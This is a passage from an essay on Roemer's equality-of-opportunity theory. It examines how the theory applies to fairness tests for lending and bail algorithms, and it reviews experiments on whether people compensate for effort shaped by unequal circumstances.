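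The same reasoning makes Roemer cautious about selective high schools. Only 10 black pupils passed the entrance exam for Stuyvesant High School in New York in 2020. He doubts that lowering the standard for disadvantaged pupils, or coaching them for the exam, would be a good policy, even if more of them got in. He would rather improve the primary schools that most of them attend, and he thinks the city may also have to end homelessness and family poverty. He admits that this would cost far more and take a long time to work. It would come too late for anyone applying now. By Roemer's theory, society would still owe these applicants compensation for their circumstances, but it might have to pay them through the tax system rather than by offering them a place.

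## Automated decisions: the method as a test of fair algorithms

Lenders, employers and courts often use computer programs to score people. The program learns from past cases which facts predict that someone will repay a loan, do well in a job or commit another crime, and the institution sets a cut-off score. Computer scientists have proposed many statistical tests of whether such a program treats groups fairly, but a program that passes one test often fails another. Some computer scientists have turned to Roemer's work to help choose between the tests.

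Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues made the first formal attempt to apply the method to algorithms in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (2018). They treat the scoring program as the policy and facts such as race or sex as circumstances. In place of effort, they use what a person ought to get, considering only the facts for which society holds them accountable. The objective is the difference between what people actually get and what they ought to get. If an employee's education and experience justify a salary of $50,000 and the program recommends $55,000, the benefit is $5,000. They leave it to others to decide which facts count as circumstances.

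### Absolute effort and relative effort

Their luck-egalitarian condition, taken from Roemer, says that at each rank of effort, benefits should have the same distribution in every type:

F(u | c, π) = F(u | c′, π)

Here F is the distribution of the benefit u, c and c′ are any two types, and π is a rank within a type. The condition compares distributions because two people of the same type and rank may get different results by chance.

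Heidari and colleagues also state a condition based on Rawls, which uses the absolute amount of effort instead of the rank π. They illustrate the difference with four job applicants, treating gender as the circumstance and years of education as effort. The women, Alice and Anna, have 5 and 3 years of education, and the men, Bob and Ben, have 5 and 7. Alice and Bob should have the same prospects under the Rawlsian condition because they have the same amount of education. Under the luck-egalitarian condition, Alice should instead have the same prospects as Ben, because each has the most education in their group, and Bob may get a worse job than Alice.

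Several common tests of fairness follow from these conditions, depending on what one assumes people ought to get. The table describes these tests for a lender.

| Test | What must be the same in every group | What people ought to get | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share accepted | The same for everyone | Rawlsian |
| Equality of odds | Share accepted among those who would repay, and among those who would default | A loan if they would repay | Rawlsian |
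| Accuracy parity | Share of correct predictions | The same for everyone, with errors counted as the benefit | Rawlsian |
| Predictive value parity | Share who would repay among those accepted, and among those refused | Whatever the program predicts | Luck-egalitarian |

Each assumption can be challenged. Equality of odds assumes that people are accountable for whether they would repay, though past injustice may have made repayment harder for some. Accuracy parity treats an error that helps someone the same as one that harms them.

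Predictive value parity assumes that people are accountable for their predicted risk. Heidari and colleagues defend this with the example of drunk drivers, whom the law punishes for the risk they create even if they hit nobody. Their other example is a program that tells students whether they are ready for an oral exam. The prediction is only advice, and the students benefit from passing. This reasoning does not apply to lending, where a favourable prediction gets someone the loan.

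The link between predictive value parity and Roemer is also weaker than it looks, because the proof treats people with the same prediction as if they had the same rank within their groups. If a program predicts that 40 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another will repay, it predicts repayment for someone at the 70th percentile of the first group and default for someone at the 70th percentile of the second. Roemer would compare these two people, but predictive value parity involves comparing only people with the same prediction. The two approaches compare the same people only if the program makes favourable predictions for the same share of each group.

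When groups differ in how often their members repay loans, an imperfect program generally cannot satisfy both equality of odds and predictive value parity. Heidari and colleagues think this conflict matters less than it seems, because the two tests rest on different views of what people are accountable for, and there is rarely a reason to hold both views at once.

A well-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a program that predicts whether people awaiting trial will commit violent crimes. Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, recount that its maker defended the program by saying its scores were equally reliable for black and white defendants. The news organization ProPublica objected that it overestimated the risk of black defendants and underestimated that of white ones. Khan and colleagues think nobody should use such a program.

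Roemer's method would be awkward to apply to bail decisions. A judge following it would release the same share of each group, starting with the least dangerous people in each, and might keep one person in jail while releasing someone more dangerous from another group. The formula leaves out possible victims, just as it leaves out a surgeon's patients.

### A lender with two cut-offs

Suppose a lender scores applicants from two types and accepts the top fifth of each. The cut-off is 700 in the advantaged type and 640 in the disadvantaged type, so the lender accepts a disadvantaged applicant who scores 650 and refuses an advantaged applicant who scores 690. On Roemer's view, the first applicant has tried harder, because the first ranks in the top fifth of their type and the second does not.

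This rule satisfies statistical parity automatically, since a fifth of any group is in its top fifth. The same is true of any rule that depends only on rank. If a(π) is the chance of acceptance at rank π, and is the same in every type, then every type's acceptance rate is

∫₀¹ a(π) dπ

If the benefit is acceptance itself, Roemer's condition implies statistical parity. Heidari and colleagues derived the same test from the Rawlsian condition by assuming that everyone ought to get the same. Under Roemer's condition, a lender can arrive at statistical parity while believing that some applicants have tried much harder than others.

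The rule fails the other tests in the table. In an invented example, each type has 1,000 applicants, and 900 of the advantaged and 800 of the disadvantaged would repay. Among the 200 accepted from each type, 194 of the advantaged and 186 of the disadvantaged would repay.

| | Advantaged type | Disadvantaged type |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 20% | 20% |
| Accepted, among those who would repay | 21.6% | 23.3% |
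| Accepted, among those who would default | 6% | 7% |
| Would repay, among those accepted | 97% | 93% |
| Correct predictions, if acceptance predicts repayment | 28.8% | 37.2% |

But statistical parity does not imply Roemer's condition. The lender could accept the top fifth of the advantaged type and a random fifth, or even the bottom fifth, of the disadvantaged type, and the acceptance rates would still be equal. An auditor who looks only at acceptance rates cannot tell whether the lender has rewarded effort.

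The test that Heidari and colleagues propose for practical use has the same weakness. They choose the program that makes the lowest group's average benefit as high as possible, while limiting the program's errors. This is Van de gaer's rule, which Roemer also listed as an alternative, and they chose it because it is easier to compute. They present it as an advantage that nobody has to specify what people ought to get. But averaging over a whole group before comparing groups ignores people's rank within their group. If a loan is worth the same to everyone, lending to the bottom fifth of the disadvantaged type scores as well as lending to the top fifth, and only the limit on errors could prevent the program from choosing the bottom fifth.

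They tried the test on records of violent crime in 1,994 American communities. With an existing method, predictions were too high or too low by nearly the same amount in mainly white communities as in the others, but the disadvantaged group's average benefit was much lower than with their own method. Because they had invented the formulas for the benefit, the result shows that closing a statistical gap can hurt the people it is meant to help, not that it usually does.

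Equal acceptance rates may also hide unequal benefits. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) works out when the common tests agree with a test based on how much people actually gain. Among people who would repay, a gap in acceptance rates produces a proportional gap in average benefit if a loan is worth the same in every group. If a loan is worth $2,000 more than a refusal, a gap of 10 percentage points is worth $200 per person. But if richer applicants can easily borrow from their parents, a loan is worth less to them, so they benefit less even when acceptance rates are equal.

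Computer scientists still disagree about whether fair algorithms should produce equal outcomes. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) credits Heidari and colleagues with a moral framework for comparing acceptance rates among qualified people, but objects that statistical parity demands the same results for two groups even if one has much better prospects. Roemer would answer that nobody is responsible for the prospects of their type. This answer has some force when a lender is distributing a benefit, but less when the lender needs to predict who will repay.

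### Measuring effort from a record

A lender's program has an applicant's credit score but no direct measure of the effort behind it. An applicant with a score of 690 may have missed payments through carelessness or because their employer went bankrupt. Roemer's defence that errors in estimating effort average out over a type doesn't help this applicant, because the lender refuses them based on their individual rank.

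Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Effort-aware Fairness*, try to measure past effort more directly. They start from two people with identical CVs, one of whom had to work much harder to earn theirs. By analogy with Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration, they multiply the change in a person's record over time by a weight for early disadvantage, such as growing up in poverty. Two people with the same effort score should get the same predictions, whatever their race or sex. They show how to calculate the measure using Maryland criminal records and a survey that followed 704 American households from 2019 to 2022.

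The measure uses facts that a single score leaves out, but it confuses effort with luck in a new way. If childhood poverty doubles the weight, a person who grew up poor gets twice as much credit as someone who didn't when both their incomes rise by $10,000, but also loses twice as much when both incomes fall by $10,000. If both incomes fell because of layoffs, the person with the harder start appears to have tried less. Someone who has worked hard for years at a steady salary gets a score of zero. Roemer's ranking avoids these particular results because it does not need a formula for how much each disadvantage holds a person back.

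### Missing and forbidden circumstances

A lender has to know applicants' types to rank them within those types. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, note that mortgage data usually do not record race. Researchers can estimate it from surnames and addresses, but the size of the unfairness they find depends a good deal on how they estimate it. This is a problem for an auditor who wants averages, and a bigger one for a lender who would have to apply a cut-off to each person. A lender that put an applicant with a score of 650 in the wrong type would refuse them a loan.

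The law may stop even a lender with perfect data from using them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders to discriminate by race or sex, so a lender could not ordinarily set cut-offs of 700 for one race and 640 for another. Lenders had some room to run special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, narrowed it in April 2026. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the new rule stops for-profit lenders from using certain protected characteristics to define who qualifies for these programmes. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* gives race, sex and religion as examples of characteristics the rule bans or restricts.

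The same rule effectively ends liability under the Act for disparate impact, which means harm to a protected group from a policy that doesn't mention that group. A lender with a single cut-off therefore has less legal reason to worry about unequal acceptance rates. The rule may not last, because the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations challenged it in court on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

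A lender could try to define types by parents' education, which the Act does not protect, but loan applications do not normally ask about it. The school figures also suggest that such types would miss much of the disadvantage connected with race.

### One decision late in life

By the time someone applies for a loan or a job, the best opportunities to help them develop have usually passed. Roemer's planner can change school budgets and taxes, but a lender can only approve a loan, refuse it or change its terms. The lender may pass every test in the table while the applicants' schools remain as unequal as before.

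Khan and colleagues' main criticism of Heidari and colleagues is that Rawls was concerned with people's chances over a lifetime, so no statistic about one decision can show that a society meets his standard. They accept Heidari and colleagues' translation of Roemer, and illustrate it with a college that takes applicants above the 80th percentile of their own group. But Roemer's theory is also about much more than one decision, so the criticism seems to apply to this translation too.

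Khan and colleagues also point out that the ranking is based only on the past. If Alice and Bob hold the same rank in different groups, Roemer's method gives both a place, but Alice may then have to work much harder to keep up. Khan and colleagues think Rawls's principle would require the college to give her tutoring and a scholarship as well. Roemer could also support this help if the objective were graduation or later earnings, but a program that only accepts or refuses people cannot provide it.

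Single decisions still matter because a first loan or job makes the next one easier to get. Khan and colleagues accept that Roemer's ranking improves people's chances in life by giving them opportunities they would probably not have had otherwise. A decision made too late to change an applicant's childhood may still come early in their career. This is a good argument for jobs with training and for loans the borrower can afford. It gives the lender a reason to consider how a loan would affect an applicant's future, which can't be learned from the applicant's rank.

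Repeated decisions can also exclude people permanently. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) simulated lending to two groups over many rounds. One constraint it tested was equality of opportunity, which in machine learning usually means equal acceptance rates among people who would repay. Under this constraint, about a quarter of one group never received a loan, and in one version of the simulation neither did about a fifth of the other group. Under a constraint of equal outcomes, everyone received loans. Roemer's ranking would not necessarily prevent such exclusion. If the same people stay in the bottom four fifths of their type, the lender refuses them every time, and each refusal may make it harder for them to rise.

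### Applicants who try again

Several researchers have therefore studied what happens to people after a refusal. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity*, Bell, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) applied Roemer's idea to applicants who improve their scores and reapply. Their rule accepts the top scorers from each group in proportion to the group's size. They tested it in a 20-round simulation that began with 1,000 applicants, with 100 places and 100 new applicants each round. They measured effort by how much applicants raised their scores before being accepted.

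The table shows the results when the weaker members of the disadvantaged group started three standard deviations behind those of the advantaged group. A ratio of 1 means that successful applicants from both groups made the same effort.

| How hard the disadvantaged group tried | Effort ratio, one cut-off | Effort ratio, ranking within groups | Extra rounds of waiting, one cut-off | Extra rounds, ranking within groups |
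|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as hard as the advantaged group | 1.43 | 0.98 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Equally hard | 1.64 | 1.21 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Twice as hard | 1.61 | 1.67 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

Ranking within groups almost removed the difference in waiting times. But when the disadvantaged group tried twice as hard, ranking slightly widened the gap in effort, although Bell and colleagues describe this as an improvement. When the groups had the same starting scores, ranking widened the gap much more, raising the effort ratio from 1.06 to 1.37. Combining ranking with a method that retrains the program lowered the ratio to between 1.06 and 1.18 in these cases. The published version, *How Much Effort Is Enough?* (2025), still presents the intervention as a success.

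The gap widens because members of a hard-working group compete only with each other. If they all try harder, they keep the same ranks and get the same number of places, just as steelworkers would keep their ranks if they all smoked less. A planner who follows Roemer would accept this. Bell and colleagues measure success by absolute effort, so the rule scores worse on their test when it works as Roemer intended.

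Fang and colleagues measure the effort that refused applicants would still have to make to be accepted. They calculate the smallest change that would get each one accepted, and compare the averages for different groups. If one applicant needs to earn $200 more and a similar applicant needs $400 more, the second faces a higher barrier, even if their groups have equal acceptance rates. In real mortgage data, refused women needed larger changes on average than refused men, even when the program passed the standard tests. Adjusting the program cut the gap by more than half and only modestly affected its predictions. A version that allowed for one change causing others, as when higher income reduces a debt ratio, cut the gap by over 90 per cent but increased the lender's expected losses.

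The lender with two cut-offs may also achieve this kind of equality by ranking applicants within types. Suppose that the types are of equal size and that scores in each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60 points. A lender making the same number of loans with a single cut-off would set it at about 676 and accept 33 per cent of the advantaged type and 7 per cent of the disadvantaged type. Refused applicants would fall short by an average of 59 points in the advantaged type and 96 in the disadvantaged type. With cut-offs of 700 for the advantaged type and 640 for the disadvantaged type, the average would be about 71 points in both. These distances match because the two curves have the same shape, and they would differ if one type's scores were more spread out. Equal distances mean equal effort only if a point is equally hard to gain in both types, and Roemer's argument about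 circumstances is a reason to doubt that it is.

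## Experiments on whether people excuse effort shaped by circumstances

Roemer wrote in 2002 that his approach "corresponds to what most people intuitively believe", namely that people should be compensated for some kinds of bad luck but held responsible for much of what they do. The claim matters because his planner takes the list of circumstances from society. If most people think about responsibility differently, a planner who follows their views must as well.

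Someone might want to compensate people for a circumstance's direct effect on their income but not for its effect on their effort. Roemer wants to compensate for both. In the 2002 paper, he first described a planner who equalizes wages among people with similar years of schooling, whatever their parents' class. He then called this version inconsistent, because a type's usual schooling is itself part of its circumstances, and replaced years of schooling with each person's rank within their type. Economists have since run experiments that show how far the public agrees with him.

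### Fifty cents or ten cents a task

The economist Peter Andre ran the most direct test in *Shallow Meritocracy* (2023). He hired Americans online to look up email addresses, which takes about two minutes each. A lottery decided whether a worker earned 50 cents or 10 cents per address. Workers who knew they would get 50 cents looked up 16.8 addresses on average, and those who knew they would get 10 cents looked up 5.0.

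Andre then asked 653 other Americans to act as observers. Each saw a pair of workers, one on each rate, and could divide their joint earnings in any way. He carried out some of these decisions to give the observers a reason to take them seriously. About half the observers judged workers who had known their rates before starting. The rest judged workers who had learned their rates only after finishing, so both had worked with the same even chance of high pay. All the observers considered the same seven splits of the work between the two workers. If they made allowance for the discouraging effect of low pay, they would give the low-rate worker more when he had known his rate from the start.

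They gave him no extra compensation on average, as he got 43.6 per cent of the money when he had known his rate and 44.1 per cent when he had not. The margin of error rules out extra compensation of more than 0.8 percentage points. When Andre combined this experiment with two variations on it, covering 2,409 observers in all, the difference was zero to one decimal place.

The observers did care about luck. They raised the low-rate worker's average share of the earnings from 31.9 per cent to about 44 per cent, mostly by paying people in proportion to the tasks they had done. Suppose the high-rate worker completes 35 tasks at 50 cents each, earning $17.50, and the low-rate worker completes 15 at 10 cents each, earning $1.50. Observers gave the low-rate worker about 26 per cent of the total, or $4.90. Roemer's planner would give him more. Fifteen tasks is three times the average for people on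 10 cents, while 35 is about twice the average for people on 50 cents. The low-rate worker therefore probably ranks higher among workers on his rate than the high-rate worker does among those on 50 cents, and should get at least half.

Ignorance of how pay affects effort does not explain the result. The observers estimated that workers did 3.46 times as many tasks for the higher rate, close to the true figure of 3.33. Andre told another group how strongly pay affected effort, showed them comments from discouraged workers and tested their understanding. This group gave the low-rate worker 43.5 per cent.

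### What the worker would have done

The observers knew how workers respond to low pay on average, but not how this worker would have responded to higher pay. Andre removed the uncertainty by asking new workers to commit in advance to a number of tasks at each rate. He then told some observers that the low-rate worker would have done as many tasks as the high-rate worker for the same pay. These observers gave him 9.7 percentage points more than observers who were told that he would have done no extra work, which almost doubled his share. Observers who weren't told what he would have done treated him much as if he would have done no extra work.

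Even with this information, many observers made no allowance for his low pay. Andre estimated how many observers held each of four views. The last column applies each view to a low-rate worker who did 15 tasks while the other worker did 35, but who would also have done 35 at the higher rate.

| View | Share of observers | What the low-rate worker should get |
|---|---|---|
| Pay people for the work they did | 40% | 30% |
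| Pay people for the work they would have done at the same rate | 28% | 50% |
| Leave the earnings alone | 16% | 8% |
| Always split the money equally | 15% | 50% |

The second view is the closest to Roemer's. An observer who held the first explained, "I went with what was. Not what could've been." More observers allowed for circumstances when the unequal rates had arisen unfairly, for instance because one worker had selfishly taken the high rate. More also did so when they were handing out a $20 bonus instead of taking money from somebody who had earned it.

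Rank lets a planner avoid asking what a steelworker would have done as a professor, but it may not solve the observers' problem. It relies on facts about groups, and Andre's observers made no use of the group average when he gave it to them. He did not tell them where each worker ranked among people on the same rate. Hearing that a man did more tasks than 90 per cent of those on 10 cents might have convinced some of the 28 per cent, because it is a fact about him as well as about the group.

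### A head start and a coin flip

In *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2024) studied whether people object less to luck when it takes the form of a head start. They paired workers who had spent five minutes turning letters into code, and gave the winner of each pair $5 and the loser nothing. For some pairs, a coin flip had a known chance of deciding the winner. For others, the researchers multiplied each worker's score by a random number between 1 and 4. A worker who solved 10 puzzles with a multiplier of 3 would beat one who solved 20 with a multiplier of 1.2, by 30 points to 24.

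The observers, from a representative panel of Americans, knew the multipliers or the chance of a coin flip but not how many puzzles anyone had solved. They chose how much of the $5 to move from the winner to the loser. Preuss and colleagues compared the two kinds of luck by calculating the chance that the worker who solved more puzzles had lost.

| Chance that the better worker lost | Share moved to the loser, coin flip | Share moved to the loser, head start |
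|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 17.9% |
| 10 to 15% | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| 25 to 30% | 34.5% | 22.8% |
| 50% | 33.6% | 29.8% |
| Average over all decisions | 27.6% | 23.4% |

The average difference is modest, but observers responded much less to the size of a head start. When the chance that the better worker had lost rose by 10 percentage points, observers moved another 3.7 percentage points of the money if the cause was a coin flip, and another 2.0 if it was a head start.

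Much of this seems to be bad arithmetic. Observers treated every increase in the difference between the two multipliers as equally important, but a small difference has most of the effect on who wins. A difference of only 0.5 raises the better worker's chance of losing from zero to about 20 per cent. When Preuss and colleagues told observers the actual chances, most of the gap between the two kinds of luck disappeared. A planner with good statistics could correct this mistake without contradicting anybody's values.

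But the experiment tests only the less controversial part of Roemer's view. The multipliers changed people's scores without noticeably changing how hard they worked, so ranking workers against others with the same multiplier would give much the same order as counting puzzles. The observers also removed only part of the effect of luck. When the outcome was pure chance, they moved about a third of the prize, but an equal split would have required moving half.

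### Poor lessons and hard tasks

Dong, Huang and Lien (2022), in *They Never Had a Chance*, found more sympathy for disadvantaged workers. In one version of their experiment, two workers studied for the same quiz, but one had material that left out crucial information. In another, both had the same material, but one got a shorter quiz with fewer chances to score. The higher scorer was initially assigned $6 and the other nothing. Observers then divided the money more equally than when opportunities had been equal, though less equally than when the winner had been chosen purely by luck. They redistributed more to the worker with incomplete material than to the one with the shorter quiz.

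Dong and colleagues contrast this result with earlier findings that people ignore unequal circumstances, but it does not contradict Andre, because their workers had equal incentives. The disadvantage lowered scores without giving anyone a reason to try less. They also found that when observers had to do a tedious checking task to find out whether opportunities had been unequal, about half declined. Those who declined redistributed about as much as those who had found out.

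Drucker (2025) found the same limited sympathy in *Difficult Merits*, an experiment that randomly gave some workers harder puzzles than others. Observers moved about 5 per cent of a pair's income towards the person with the harder puzzles. Drucker estimates that 25 per cent of observers compensated for difficulty and 55 per cent paid for performance regardless of difficulty. Workers dividing their own earnings were less generous, and those with easier puzzles gave their partners nothing extra for the disadvantage. This suggests that taxpayers may not behave like neutral observers.

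In a second experiment, everyone had puzzles of the same difficulty, but some people solved them faster. Drucker estimates that none of the observers compensated the slower workers. If the public shares this view of talent, a planner who follows public opinion would take IQ off the list of circumstances, which would sharply cut the equal-opportunity tax rate in the Netherlands. But opinion may depend on what people know. Drucker describes an experiment by Pogliano in which observers gave more to the less productive worker after learning that genes play a large part in mathematical performance.

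Cappelen, Liu and colleagues (2024) come closest to replicating Andre's result outside the United States. In *Fairness in a Society of Unequal Opportunities*, they studied Americans and Scandinavians and found that a large majority accepted inequality between people whose circumstances had shaped their choices. Unlike Andre, they think misunderstanding is part of the reason, because observers attributed some of the effect of unequal opportunities to differences in productivity. Americans and right-wing voters accepted more of the inequality than others did. The result for Americans fits Roemer's expectation that they would excuse less than Swedes.

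### From email addresses to schools, hospitals and taxes

The workers in these experiments were adults who lost a few dollars because of a disadvantage that lasted minutes. A rate of 10 cents may discourage a worker today, but it doesn't shape his idea of what work is worth, as growing up without books did for the boy in Roemer's reply to Dworkin. People who hold an adult responsible for giving up may not hold a ten-year-old responsible. Observers also judged one pair at a time, and someone who refuses to guess what a particular worker would have done might still agree that schools with many poor pupils need more money.

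Views about wages may also be a poor predictor of views about medicine. A person can think that pay should depend on work and also that a steelworker should get cancer treatment no matter how long he smoked. Andre's results may not apply to tax either, because the observers could move money at no cost, whereas the equal-opportunity tax would lower average earnings in the United States.

Andre tried to get closer to ordinary life with hypothetical stories. In one, a black employee has a racist boss who has never promoted anyone of colour. The employee decides not to work hard for a promotion, and a white colleague who does work hard gets it, along with a $10,000 bonus. On average, respondents gave the black employee 14 per cent of the bonus, or about 28 per cent if they knew he would have worked as hard as his colleague under a fair boss. In a separate survey, 81 per cent called the unequal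 circumstances unfair, yet 96 per cent called the unequal outcome fair.

Another story is close to Roemer's example of the boy. A man from a poor family, who always heard that the poor stay poor, never works hard and earns $25,000 a year. A man from a rich family works hard and earns $125,000. Respondents raised the poorer man's share of their combined income from 17 to 24 per cent, which would be a transfer of about $11,000 a year. They chose almost the same share when they learned that he would have worked no harder with a better upbringing, so they must have had some other motive for most of the transfer, such as a dislike of large inequalities. Voters might therefore support some of the redistribution that Roemer recommends while rejecting his reason for it.

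### Correcting the public or following it

If people judge real policies as they judged these workers, a planner who follows public opinion can keep a list of circumstances but may have to stop judging effort by a person's rank within their type. The planner would return to comparing people who had done the same amount, the version Roemer called inconsistent. The median steelworker would then get less help with his medical bills than the median professor, because he had smoked for longer.

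One response is that the method should correct popular judgment. Of the people who thought the racist boss's treatment of his staff unfair, 95 per cent still thought the result fair, even though the racism gave the black employee a good reason not to try. Roemer can fairly ask them how they reconcile the two judgments. The 28 per cent of observers who would allow for circumstances if they knew their effect could use his method to do so for large groups. Popular beliefs about effort may also be partly self-serving. *Misperceiving economic success* (2025) reports that, in an American experiment, economic rewards changed people's beliefs about how far success depends on effort, and successful people preferred not to learn the real reasons.

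This response does not apply to the 40 per cent who would pay for the work done even when they know what the worker would have done at the higher rate. They are not mistaken about the facts, and two reasons support their view. The person who did the extra tasks gave up time and energy, and people might work less if they could be paid for what they would have done. To overrule them, the planner needs a moral theory of responsibility, which Roemer designed the planner to do without.

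The other response is that the method loses the political justification Roemer gave it. Most people want to compensate for some bad luck, as he said in 2002, but that is not enough to justify measuring effort by rank. He would have to defend rank as a disputed moral principle, much as he defends his age of consent. Taking society's view from its most influential members would not help him. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, found that business students at an Ivy League university chose considerably more unequal earnings than the average American, whether the inequality came from luck or merit.

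The second response describes Roemer's pragmatic planner more accurately, because the planner cannot both defer to society and correct it. How much this matters depends on the policy. Andre expects that people who ignore circumstances when they reward effort will support equalizing those circumstances before anyone makes the choices in question. If so, the public would support extra spending on poor children's schools, which Roemer prefers anyway, but would give much less support to compensating adults who had already been through bad schools.
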